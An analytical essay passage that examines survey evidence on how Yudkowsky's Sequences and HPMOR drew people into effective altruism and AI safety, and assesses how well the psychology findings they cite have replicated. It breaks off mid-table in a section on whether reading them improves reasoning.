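Yudkowsky's works were among the few items that did well on several of the measures. The others included the works of Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and local and university groups. LessWrong and CFAR were in a second group, whose position depended more on the measure. Rose had asked respondents to keep LessWrong separate from the Sequences and Yudkowsky's other writing, so the high position of Yudkowsky's works doesn't simply reflect the website's popularity. But the results don't separate the Sequences from his other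 works.

Even the highest-ranked of the 34 items got no more than 10% of the points. Books, blogs and other writings together got 20–30% of the credit that respondents gave to items on the list. On the one measure that also counted direct contact with particular people, writings got about 15% and those people got about 30%. So even for people who had read Yudkowsky, a conversation with a friend or colleague may often have mattered more than his writing.

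The answers depended partly on how Rose asked the question. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents chose from a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they answered without one. Of the 50 respondents Rose checked in detail, about a fifth had named one organisation or work as a top influence, then preferred a different one after seeing the list. Yudkowsky did well on several measures, so his position is less likely to be an accident of wording.

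Open Philanthropy also gave some people's answers more weight, based on its rough guesses about the value of their careers. OpenAI looked much better in the weighted results because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. A reader who doubts that working at OpenAI does good has reason to prefer the unweighted results.

### Who disliked the rationalist influences

Ten of the 34 items were rationalist or close to it. On average, respondents who had an opinion were more likely to feel negatively about these items than about the others. They also more often said that these items had hindered them. There were exceptions, and the item with the lowest score, for which only 17% of non-neutral feelings were positive, wasn't one of the ten.

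This fits the disagreement over whether to recommend the essays, since the same thing can help many people and put off others. Still, for all but a few items, less than 10% of the points came from people who said the item had held them back.

The survey probably understates how many people the rationalist items put off because, as Rose points out, it mostly records success stories. Someone who disliked the Sequences but stayed in effective altruism could say so, but someone who gave up on the whole subject after reading them would probably never have received an invitation. If the essays drew in 50 people and drove away 50 others who would otherwise have joined, a survey of those who stayed would include the first group and almost nobody from the second.

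### How the same people first heard of these ideas

Rose also read respondents' accounts of how they first came across effective altruism or related ideas, such as rationality and existential risk. A somewhat larger share had come through LessWrong and HPMOR than in a broader survey of effective altruists that year. Half had heard of the ideas by age 20, and the median year for first hearing of them was 2015.

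Another person played some part in 79 of the 217 cases, and it was often hard to decide whether to credit the person or the text. In Open Philanthropy's example, a friend casually mentions HPMOR to someone, who reads it all and then spends a lot of time on LessWrong. Rose credited the book in this case because the friend's part was small. A recommendation to try the Sequences didn't count as an introduction by a friend either. This rule is reasonable, but a different one would have credited friends more and texts less.

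### The EA Surveys

Since 2014, the EA Survey, which is open to anyone who considers themselves an effective altruist, has asked people where they first heard of the movement. LessWrong was the most common answer in 2014, at 39.1%. That year's survey drew 2,408 people, but the main analysis used only the 813 who gave enough answers and considered themselves members of the movement.

LessWrong's share then fell sharply. In 2019, 9.6% of the 2,137 people who answered the question had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, level with 80,000 Hours and behind personal contacts at 14%. In 2024, LessWrong's share was 7.7% among men and 3.6% among women, which suggests 6% or 7% overall. By then, 17.9% had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew and 15.8% from 80,000 Hours.

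By 2020, podcasts had become a new way for people to discover effective altruism. According to *EA Survey 2020*, 15.2% of those who got involved that year had first heard of the movement on a podcast. Many of them had probably listened to the writer Sam Harris, who interviewed the philosopher William MacAskill about effective altruism that year.

Few effective altruists now name Yudkowsky himself as their introduction. In 2024, some of those who had come through a book, article or blog post mentioned specific authors, and Singer accounted for 34.7% of these mentions, MacAskill for 18.9% and Yudkowsky for 3.7%. Of the 111 people who mentioned a particular book, 4.5% chose HPMOR. The novel's reach was greater than this, because others who had read it gave LessWrong as their answer.

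LessWrong looks more important when people are asked what helped them get involved after they first heard of effective altruism. In 2014, 44.1% said LessWrong had been important, and since 2017 around 20% have said so. Respondents could choose as many influences as they liked, and in 2024 they chose almost four on average. Even so, about three times as many people now say LessWrong helped them get involved as say they first heard of the movement there. Some of them presumably read the essays only after a friend or a careers website had got them interested.

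Other comparisons also show the decline. Moss, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found in the 2018 survey that people who had joined earlier were more likely to cite LessWrong, while about half of those who joined in 2017 or 2018 cited 80,000 Hours. *EA Survey 2022* also reports that LessWrong had become less important for getting involved.

People who came through LessWrong may be unusually active. In the 2018 survey data, Rethink Priorities found that members of the EA Forum were more likely than other respondents to have first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong. This may be partly because LessWrong brought in more people in the early years, and they had had longer to become involved.

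### Whether the early figure is too high

The 39.1% for 2014 may exaggerate LessWrong's role in bringing people into the movement, because LessWrong readers were among those invited to take the survey. *Surveys*, LessWrong's index of posts about surveys, lists an announcement of it from May 2014. If many respondents came from that announcement, LessWrong readers would be overrepresented in the results.

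The 2024 data give some idea of how large this effect can be. That year, 8.4% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through Scott Alexander's blog, now called Astral Codex Ten. Excluding people who reached the survey through the blog lowered the share to 4.6%. The same proportional cut would reduce LessWrong's 39.1% in 2014 to about 21%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has reported a similar check for 2014. The cut may also be too large, because people who follow a link from a blog often did discover the movement there.

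A falling share doesn't have to mean fewer people. If 39% of the 100 people who joined a movement one year came through LessWrong, and 6% of the 1,000 who joined ten years later did, the number would have risen from 39 to 60. Effective altruism and AI safety both grew a great deal after 2014, so the essays could have reached as many newcomers as before even if their share fell sharply.

### What LessWrong's own readers say

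LessWrong members also run a census of the site's readers in most years. In December 2024, 279 people took it, and about 270 of them said how much of the Sequences they had read. The table compares them with the roughly 550 people who answered the same question in 2023.

| Amount read | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or nearly all | 38.2% | 41.1% |
| About 75% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| About 50% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
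| About 25% | 9.4% | 5.2% |
| Some, but less than 25% | 17.0% | 15.9% |
| All or nearly all of the Highlights | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Knew of them but had never looked | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| Had never heard of them | 2.9% | 3.0% |

These figures are high for such a long collection. In 2024, nearly two-thirds had read at least half of it, and only about one in ten had read none of it. Few had read only the Highlights.

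HPMOR was the most common way of finding LessWrong, accounting for 28.5% of answers in 2023 and 21.9% in 2024, nine years after Yudkowsky finished it. Alexander's blogs came next in 2024 with 17.3%, followed by friends with 12.7% and other blogs with 10.4%. Another 7.7% had been there since the Overcoming Bias days. Only 5% came from an effective altruism site.

HPMOR still brings in new people, though the numbers are small. Of 42 people counted as having joined in the past year, eight came through the novel and nine through Alexander's blogs. The 42 probably include some people who didn't say how long they had been members, since only 26 reported a year or less.

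Census respondents are unlikely to be typical readers. In 2024, 27.1% said that one of their posts had reached LessWrong's front page, and the organiser didn't believe this was true of users in general. More than half had taken an earlier census. People who write posts and fill in long questionnaires about the site are probably more likely to have read the Sequences, so 41% is almost certainly too high for LessWrong readers as a whole.

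Participation has also fallen since peaking at 3,083 in 2016, and many respondents appear in more than one community's survey. In *2022 Survey Results*, nearly half of those who answered said they had also taken that year's survey of Alexander's readers. If both surveys find that HPMOR is popular, that is partly because many of the same people took both.

A newer census ran from December 2025 to January 2026. Its organiser planned to publish an analysis later that month, but LessWrong's index, which has entries up to February 2026, lists no results.

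### How many LessWrong readers are in AI safety

The 2024 census also asked whether respondents belonged to several neighbouring communities. For AI alignment, 62 people (23.8%) said yes, 75 (28.8%) chose "sorta" and 123 (47.3%) said no. By profession, 15.4% of respondents worked on or studied AI, though not necessarily AI safety.

The published totals don't show how many of the 62 had read the Sequences. Since 111 people had read nearly all of them, the overlap could be anywhere from none to all 62. It is probably large, because most people in the census had read a good deal. Even so, that wouldn't show that the essays came first. Someone could find LessWrong by searching for alignment research and read the Sequences later because people there often refer to them.

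In *Open Thread Autumn 2025* (2025), a student describes finding LessWrong through the novel HPMOR and starting a university group for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The novel seems to have been only one influence, since the student had also left a religion and credited "taking death seriously" with the decision to spend time differently.

The other newcomer, who posted in *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, was a research fellow studying the mathematics of agents, a topic closely related to alignment. He had been reading LessWrong since 2023, after finding it while looking for material on rationality, and called the Sequences "quite revealing". These two introductions show that the essays and HPMOR still reach people who become active in AI safety, but two people who chose to introduce themselves are not enough to tell how common either path is.

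### Surveys of alignment researchers and students

Surveys of people in alignment would be better evidence, but the available ones have mostly asked about other things. In one survey from the summer of 2022, 99 people, most of them interested in alignment research or already doing it, rated 24 introductory and research resources. The list included *Superintelligence*, the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, Robert Miles's videos and conversations with researchers, but not the Sequences or HPMOR.

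Those with paid jobs in the field ranked the AGI Safety Fundamentals course first and Miles's videos second as recommendations for someone trying to enter it. Newcomers gave both much the same scores. This fits the move towards material directly about AI, but it shows what people recommended in 2022, not how they had started in the field.

Course organisers have similar gaps in their data. In one survey of AGI Safety Fundamentals participants, 61 people described their plans for after the course, and most wanted a job, internship or fellowship. The published summary doesn't cover what they had read beforehand. Figures on how many applicants to the main research fellowships had read the Sequences also seem to be unpublished. A single question on the application forms would provide them, and asking it every year would show whether the share of new researchers who had read the essays was falling.

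### Why a first contact is not a cause

The EA Surveys are a poor substitute for figures on how people came to AI safety because effective altruists also work on global poverty, animal welfare and other problems. A person who heard of the movement on LessWrong may give money for malaria nets and never work on AI. The surveys can also miss people who do work on AI safety, such as a machine-learning engineer who joins a company's safety team without any connection to effective altruism.

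Many people who move from effective altruism to AI started with another cause. Earlier analyses of the EA Survey found that about 60% of longtermists had previously prioritized a different cause. If someone joined because of Singer's arguments about poverty and became worried about AI two years later, the survey records Singer as the first contact. That record doesn't show whether the Sequences were the main reason for the later change or had no influence on it.

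It is also hard to know what would have happened without the essays. A mathematics student who read the novel HPMOR in 2011 had few other ways to hear about AI risk. A similar student in 2024 would have seen the subject in the news within weeks, so the novel might have made little difference even if it came first. A count of the people the essays brought in has to exclude those who would have come to AI safety anyway, and people are bad at judging whether they would have.

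### A rough estimate by period

Nobody can turn these surveys into a total number of people, because there is no reliable count of how many entered AI safety each year, but it is possible to estimate roughly what share first encountered the subject through LessWrong, the essays or HPMOR.

The EA Survey suggests that between a fifth and two-fifths of people who entered effective altruism before 2015 came through the essays, depending on how much the survey's announcement on LessWrong distorted the 2014 result. The share in AI safety was probably higher, perhaps more than half, because much of the early discussion of AI risk took place on LessWrong, while effective altruism also attracted people interested in charity and global poverty.

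For 2015 to 2019, a reasonable lower estimate is that a tenth of the people who came to AI safety did so through the essays. LessWrong accounted for about that share in the 2019 EA Survey, and for more in Open Philanthropy's group, which was closer to AI safety. A third would be a generous upper estimate, since by then only about a fifth of effective altruists said LessWrong had been important to them at all.

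Since 2020 the share has probably been below a tenth. It could be much lower, because so many people now come to AI safety through courses, machine learning jobs or the news. Many of them will have read some of the essays after becoming interested in AI, but none of these surveys shows how many.

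## Whether the psychology in the essays has held up

People who come to AI risk through the Sequences also learn a good deal of psychology. Yudkowsky finished the essays in 2009, shortly before psychologists began repeating well-known experiments on a large scale and failing to reproduce many of the results. LessWrong's *Replication Crisis*, a page that collects posts on the subject, acknowledges that some of the failed findings seemed relevant to rationality and had appeared in the site's early posts.

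Psychologists often report the size of an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. When d is 0.2, which counts as small, a random member of the group with the higher average outscores a random member of the other about 56% of the time. When d is 0.8, which counts as large, this happens about 71% of the time.

### Findings that have held

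In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations countries in Africa was above or below the number it showed. They then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 45% among people who saw the wheel stop at 65 and 25% among those who saw it stop at 10. In another experiment, students had five seconds to guess the product 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, which is 40,320. Their median guess was 512, compared with 2,250 when the same numbers ran from 8 down to 1.

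Anchoring has one of the best replication records in psychology. Many Labs, a 2014 project that ran the same set of experiments on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, tested it with four questions, including the height of Mount Everest. All four effects were larger than in the original study, with d above 1. However, people could have reasonably treated these anchors as hints. Someone who hears that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet may suspect that it isn't ten times that height. Irrelevant numbers seem to have less influence. A teacher who uses the United Nations question in class commented under the essay that it works, but with smaller effects than Tversky and Kahneman reported. Shanks and colleagues (2020) couldn't reproduce the finding that a background number, such as one in a restaurant's name, changes what people expect to pay.

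Another commenter told Yudkowsky that his explanation, that people start at the anchor and adjust too little, was a few years out of date. By then, psychologists thought this happened mainly when people came up with the anchor themselves. When an experimenter supplies it, people tend to think of facts that fit it, and they base their estimates on those facts. This affects the practical advice, because rewarding accuracy helps with the first process but does little about the second.

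The **conjunction fallacy** is the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. *Conjunction Fallacy* uses Tversky and Kahneman's example of Bill, whose description makes him sound like an accountant and nothing like a musician. Most people thought Bill was more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz, which is impossible because every accountant who plays jazz also plays jazz. Among 32 Stanford graduate students who had taken advanced courses in probability and statistics, 83% made the same mistake.

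Critics have long suspected that the wording causes the mistake. In the best-known version, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and choose between "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". They might take the first option to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Someone raised this on a mailing list, and Yudkowsky replied in *Re: The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (2006) that experimenters had disproved it many times.

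One of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with dice supports him. They offered students $25 if a chosen sequence came up while they rolled a die with four green faces and two red ones. Two of the options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never be the better bet. Starting from any given roll, their chances are:

P(RGRRR) = (2/3) × (1/3)⁴ ≈ 0.8%

P(GRGRRR) = (2/3)² × (1/3)⁴ ≈ 0.5%

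About 65% of the students still chose the longer sequence, presumably because its extra green made it look more like the die. Nobody could have taken the shorter sequence to mean "and no green before it". *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, a post on Jason Collins's blog, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that this bias had been questioned so often that it was now "among the best replicated". He also cites an experiment in which one group judged how closely each statement resembled Linda and another judged how probable it was. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.99.

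The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have a better objection. They argue that "probable" has several everyday meanings and that people reason well when a question is about counts, as the doctors in the mammogram problem did. Tversky and Kahneman had seen the effect of counts themselves. When they asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, about 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100, only about 25% did. *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure* (Neace, Michaud and colleagues, 2008) reports five experiments testing whether counting was what helped. It concludes that either wording could reduce the error if the question made it clear that one group was part of the other.

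The error is real, but its size depends a lot on how the question is asked. In 2021 Chandrashekar and colleagues tested about a thousand people and found that the error persisted even when the question used frequencies or clearer wording. Scott Alexander writes in *Here's Why Automaticity Is Real Actually* that it also occurs among clever people and when money is at stake. He says that even Gigerenzer criticized the effect as artificial and irrelevant to real life but didn't deny that it exists.

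**Hindsight bias** is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that one could have predicted it. Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight Bias* describes an experiment about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Researchers told some students how the war had ended, giving different groups different outcomes, and asked how likely each outcome would have seemed beforehand. Each group rated the outcome it had heard as more likely than the other groups did. The bias is real, though usually modest. A 2004 review of 95 studies found an average effect size (d) of 0.39. Chen and colleagues repeated another early experiment in 2021 with close to 900 people and found a somewhat larger effect.

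The evidence for the **planning fallacy**, people's habit of underestimating how long their projects will take, comes more from many kinds of records than from exact replications. In the study Yudkowsky cites in *Planning Fallacy*, students gave dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish an academic project, but only 13%, 19% and 45% finished by those dates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2002) found a similar pattern in the costs of 258 large transport projects. Nine in ten cost more than planned, and the average overrun across all the projects was 28%.

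Flyvbjerg thought most of the people who made those forecasts were lying to get their projects approved, which isn't a bias in Yudkowsky's sense. People also tend to overestimate how long very short tasks will take. Neither point much weakens Yudkowsky's advice to ignore the details of the plan and ask how long similar projects took, since that works whether the planner is mistaken or lying.

**Asch's conformity experiments** from the 1950s have also held up, although they belong to social psychology, where failed replications are more common. Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. As Yudkowsky reports, three-quarters of the participants went along with the actors at least once. Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people in Switzerland. On average, participants gave the wrong answer about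 a third of the time, close to Asch's own figure. When correct answers earned money, the error rate was still a quarter. An earlier review of 133 studies found that conformity in the United States had fallen since the 1950s, so the figures may depend on the time and place.

### Findings that look weaker now

*Scope Insensitivity* is one of the essays effective altruists cite most. It begins with three groups who said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Their answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. Yudkowsky thinks the number of birds hardly matters because people either picture one exhausted bird covered in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel, or pay enough to feel they have done their duty.

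Exxon commissioned the bird study after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, when the company expected to end up in court. Surveys like this one are used to put a price on environmental damage, so Exxon stood to benefit if they looked unreliable. That doesn't make the figures false, but other surveys have often found that people will pay more to save more, though not in proportion. In one of Yudkowsky's own examples, when the risk from drinking water rose by a factor of 600, people would pay $15.23 instead of $3.78 to remove it. That is about four times as much, or roughly two-thirds more for every tenfold increase in risk. People also respond more to the numbers when they see several side by side.

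People disagree about whether this is a mistake. One commenter wrote that if they paid $100 to save ten swans, saving 100,000 at the same rate would cost a million dollars, which they didn't have. It might also make sense to give a fair share, say $50, and trust others to do the same. A limited budget explains why nobody offers a million dollars, but not why people offered as much for 2,000 birds as for 20,000. The fair-share explanation is better, though a larger problem should usually call for a larger share.

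The evidence on the **bystander effect** has changed more. In *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky writes that larger groups are less likely to act in an emergency, "not just individually, but collectively". His main example is an experiment by Latané and Darley in which smoke came into a waiting room. Of the people who waited alone, 75% reported it. In groups of three, somebody reported it only 38% of the time (three of eight groups).

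The same researchers' other famous experiment is weaker evidence for the collective claim. Each student heard what sounded like someone having a seizure over an intercom. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% helped before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. The four others were recordings, so 31% is the chance that one particular person helps. If five real people each had that chance and acted independently, at least one would help 84% of the time (1 − 0.69⁵), so the victim would be about as likely to get help as with a single witness.

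Later evidence supports a smaller effect on individuals. Fischer and colleagues combined studies with more than 7,000 participants in 2011 and found an effect of about a third of a standard deviation, which was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Philpot and colleagues later watched security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during about 90% of them, and this was more likely when more people were present. Yudkowsky's claim that larger groups are collectively less likely to act therefore looks wrong as a general rule. The smoke experiment may still be a good guide to unclear dangers, since smoke in a waiting room is much harder to recognise as an emergency than a street fight.

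In *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, Yudkowsky presents the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's claim that people can't understand a statement without at first believing it. Descartes thought that people understand a statement before deciding whether to believe it, while Spinoza thought that they accept it as they understand it and reject it afterwards if they have reason to. If Spinoza was right, distraction should make people remember false statements as true, but not true ones as false.

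Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested this with unfamiliar statements labelled true or false. People correctly identified 55% of the true statements without an interruption and 58% with one. For false statements, interruptions lowered accuracy from 55% to 35%. In a follow-up, people read crime reports in which the text colour marked the false details, and then recommended a prison sentence. Distracted readers recommended 11.15 years on average when the false details made the crime sound worse and 5.83 when they made it sound better. Readers who weren't distracted recommended 7.03 and 6.03.

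A commenter soon pointed to a 2005 paper by Hasson and colleagues that disputed the strongest form of this claim. Many of Gilbert's statements told people little if they were false, such as that an invented word *doesn't* mean "star". Hasson's group used statements that were informative either way, and interruptions no longer made people more likely to believe the false ones. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (2019), Vorms, Harris and Hahn repeated one of Gilbert's experiments with claims about the real world. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but less often when they were implausible. This suggests that distracted people fall back on what already seems likely. Vorms and colleagues presented the result as a conference poster, and some philosophers and psychologists still defend Gilbert.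 *Belief*, a philosophical paper, uses his experiments as evidence that information people take in while distracted functions as a belief. "We believe everything we're told" now looks too strong, but people do seem bad at discarding plausible claims when they are busy.

### Findings that have failed

"Priming" refers to two very different claims. The first is that seeing a word makes related words easier to recognise, so people who have just seen "water" are quicker to identify "drink" as a word. This is well established, and Yudkowsky begins *Priming and Contamination* with it. The second is that a brief reminder of something can change how people behave or what they value, and the evidence for this has held up very badly.

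FORRT, a network of researchers who promote open science, lists many of the failures in *Reversals & Replications*. Volunteers compiled the list and nobody has checked all of it, but the pattern is clear. The table gives some of the clearest cases.

| Reminder and supposed effect | Original result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| American flag: more conservative views | 191 and 70 people, d = 0.50 | 6,082 people, d = 0.03 |
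| Professors: better trivia scores | 43 to 95 people per experiment, 13.2% better | 4,493 people, 0.02% better |
| Money: more support for the social system | 30 to 168 people, d = 0.80 | 136 people, d = 0.07 |
| Cleanliness: milder moral judgements | 40 and 44 people, d = −0.60 and −0.85 | 208 and 126 people, d = −0.01 and 0.01 |
| Honesty: more honest answers | 64 people, d = 1.21 | 149 and 152 people, d = 0.18 and −0.14 |

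The flag result came from Many Labs, the same project that strongly replicated anchoring. In the most famous case, two experiments with 30 people each seemed to show that words about old age made people walk more slowly. Doyen and colleagues repeated the test with 120 people and found almost no effect (d = 0.10).

*Priming and Contamination* doesn't mention the walking study. Its main evidence, apart from word recognition, is an anchoring experiment about the temperature in Germany. People who had considered whether the annual average was above or below 5°C were faster to recognise words like "snow", and people who had considered 20°C were faster with words like "sun". But Yudkowsky concludes that a single quick image can set off confirmation bias, after which "the bottom line is already decided". That claim is as dramatic as anything in the failed literature, and nothing in the essay shows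 it to be true. One reader protested that an image flashed on a screen "will not rewrite all your utility functions", and said that similar exaggerations had once left them paranoid about outside influences.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky says researchers have shown that signs such as "Limit 12 per customer" make shoppers buy more, and cites a 1998 paper by Brian Wansink and two colleagues. In 2018 Cornell University found that Wansink had committed research misconduct, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers. The shop study may still be right, but readers have little reason to rely on it.

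Other writers on LessWrong went further than Yudkowsky. In his 2009 post *Never Leave Your Room*, Scott Alexander largely accepted the reported effects of reminders on behaviour. LessWrong's *Priming* page links to the post but now carries a warning that this research fared badly in the replication crisis.

In 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif divided 22 boys at Robbers Cave, a summer camp in Oklahoma, into two groups and made them compete. The groups soon burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. The hostility faded when they had to work together to fix the water supply. In *The Robbers Cave Experiment*, Yudkowsky uses this as a small model of how political sides form, and emphasises how quickly the boys turned on one another.

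In *The Lost Boys* (2018), Gina Perry draws on Sherif's papers and interviews with former campers to describe a similar camp that he ran the year before. The boys there had made friends before he divided them into groups. His staff tried to provoke a fight by damaging the boys' belongings and letting each group blame the other, but the boys began to suspect the adults, and Sherif gave up. The study he published was of the later camp, where the groups did become hostile. In 1983 Tyerman and Spencer reported that scouts who already knew each other competed at camp without becoming hostile. Other experiments provide good evidence that people favour their own group, even when the groups are arbitrary. But one camp where adults encouraged conflict can't show that competition quickly or naturally leads to hostility.

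The last case is **Festinger's doomsday group**. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Leon Festinger and two colleagues sent observers to join the group in secret. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that when nothing happened, the believers became more committed and started looking for converts. Festinger explained this by "cognitive dissonance", the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions. In his account, people who had given up jobs and possessions found it easier to believe more strongly than to admit they had been wrong.

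In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that nearly the opposite happened. The group had been seeking converts well before the date. Afterwards, Martin took back her prediction, and the group soon broke up. Kelly also found that the observers had influenced events, in part by inventing messages from the spirit world. He argued that Festinger and his colleagues knew their central claims were false.

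A large experiment had already cast doubt on one of the main laboratory methods for studying dissonance. Researchers ask students to write an essay against their own views, and make some of them feel that they chose to. The theory predicts that those students will change their minds more, because they can't blame the experimenter. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this with almost 4,900 people in 39 laboratories. Students who wrote against their views did move towards the position they had defended, compared with students who wrote about something neutral. But feeling that they had a choice made no clear difference, and that predicted effect was what distinguished dissonance from simpler explanations, such as persuading oneself by thinking up arguments.

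Yudkowsky's explanation in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, that the moderates leave first, doesn't depend on Festinger's. But both try to explain why groups come back stronger after a failure, and the most famous case of this probably didn't happen. In studies of other failed prophecies, some groups recruited harder and others fell apart. Yudkowsky may be right about who leaves, but readers can't assume that a public failure will make a group more extreme.

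### How the record compares with the rest of social science

Of these eleven findings, five have held, three look weaker and three have failed, if priming means the effects of reminders on behaviour. That is roughly the record of social science generally. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026) retested claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They got a statistically significant result in the same direction for 49.3% of the papers, and for 49.0% of the 58 in psychology. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones, so the share of variation in one measure explained by the other fell from about 6% to 1%. An older collection, Gavin Leech's *Reversals in psychology*, puts the replication rate for classic results in social psychology at 40–65%.

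The comparison is loose. Tyner and colleagues judged replication in 13 ways, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. They chose papers at random before practical limits narrowed the sample, whereas the eleven findings here are famous and most are decades older. But the type of research seems to matter more than its age. A 2015 project repeated about a hundred psychology studies and replicated half of those in cognitive psychology but a quarter of those in social psychology. Four of the five findings that have held up concern how individuals estimate and predict, which is also the psychology Yudkowsky uses most. Those that failed are mostly about groups or hidden influences on behaviour.

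LessWrong members have complained for years that nobody has done a complete audit of the essays, which would give a better answer. One member suggested checking every study in the Sequences and had built tools to help people share the work, but nobody volunteered. Another doubted that it would be worth the effort, arguing that rationalists don't base most of their reasoning on academic papers and that CFAR judged its techniques by how they worked in practice. The first called this "awfully convenient" and said that the findings couldn't now be dismissed as unimportant, because Yudkowsky had presented them as facts, often as surprising ones that should change readers' minds.

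No complete audit seems to have appeared since. By mid-2026 LessWrong's page on the replication crisis linked to dozens of posts, including one about Kelly's paper, but not to any review of the essays as a whole. A series called *(Re)Reading the Sequences* began in July 2026 with one of the 26 groups of essays, the one that includes anchoring and priming.

### Which lessons survive

Some of the lessons are rules of probability, which hold regardless of what the experiments found. The experiments only measure how often people break them. One such rule is that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. If a forecast depends on five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the whole forecast has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). That applies both to a detailed story about how AI takes over the world and to one about how everything turns out fine. Conservation of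 expected evidence is also a rule of probability, as is the need to combine a likelihood ratio with a prior.

The lesson of *Scope Insensitivity* rests on the moral premise that every bird matters equally. Anyone who accepts this should want to do more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, whatever Exxon's respondents said, and anyone who rejects it won't be moved by the survey. The advice to plan by looking at past projects does depend on evidence, since it works only if new projects go much the same way, and the evidence that they do is strong.

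Other lessons lose most of their support. Yudkowsky concludes from Gilbert's experiments that people should be careful even when they glance at a newspaper in the supermarket, which looks excessive in light of the later studies. Readers also have much less reason to think that a passing image can settle their opinions, or that the behaviour of boys at a summer camp shows how politics works. *Priming effects are fake, but framing effects are real*, an article that Jacobine (2025) shared on LessWrong, points out that researchers once treated both kinds of effect as evidence that barely noticeable influences can easily change people's judgements. *Priming and Contamination* encourages the same impression. The effects that have lasted are narrower. An anchor changes people's guesses about things they know little about, but this doesn't show that it changes their politics.

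For AI risk, the damage is limited, because the main argument, about whether a powerful AI would share human values, doesn't use these experiments. Yudkowsky uses the psychology mostly to explain why people haven't taken the danger seriously. His chapter *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, written in the same years as the early essays, discusses hindsight bias, the conjunction fallacy, anchoring, scope neglect and bystander apathy as reasons people might misjudge a threat to the whole species. Some of these explanations are now much better supported than others. For instance, if someone in a crowd usually does help, bystander apathy is a poor explanation for why more people don't work on AI risk. A simpler possibility is that many of them have heard the argument and don't believe it.

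## Whether reading the essays improves reasoning

The Sequences are worth recommending as training in how to think only if reading them improves people's reasoning. No experiment has tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from comparing LessWrong members who have read different amounts of the Sequences. There is also a follow-up study of people who took CFAR's workshops, and a larger body of experiments on other kinds of training.

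### Prediction scores in the LessWrong census

The organiser of the 2024 LessWrong census wanted to know whether anything the community does makes people more rational. One test used predictions members had made in the previous year's census, since most of the outcomes were known by then.

The **Brier score** measures how accurate such predictions are. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. A forecaster who says 80% on ten days averages 0.16 if it rains on eight of them. If it rains on only five, the average is 0.34, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

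Eighty people answered all six questions, which included whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024, whether Hamas would still rule Gaza that June, and whether the respondent's guess at the weight of a Mars rover was within 10% of the truth. The average score was 0.213, and the 35 people who had read nearly all of the Sequences did almost exactly as well, averaging 0.212. The best scorer had read less than a quarter of the essays, and the worst had read nearly all of them.

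By subtraction, the other 45 people averaged 0.214. The comparison is weak evidence that the essays don't help, because with groups this small and scores this varied, chance could easily move the difference by 0.03 in either direction. There were also only six questions, and a Brier score reflects what people know as well as how they reason. Someone who followed AI news closely had an advantage on the GPT-5 question that didn't come from better reasoning.

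### A hidden test for the conjunction fallacy

The same organiser also tested members for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake people make in the "Linda the bank teller" problem. People tend to notice the trap if they see both versions of the question, so the organiser split respondents by odd or even date of birth. One half gave separate probabilities for new tariffs under President Trump and for spending cuts by DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office. The other half gave a single probability for both happening.

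The table shows the average answers. The figures for people who hadn't read nearly all the essays come from subtracting those who had from the total.

| Group | Tariffs | Cuts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 36.4% | 23.1% | 25.9% |
| Had read nearly all the Sequences | 36.0% | 22.7% | 19.1% |
| Everyone else | 36.7% | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| In the community over five years | 33.0% | 17.1% | 22.2% |

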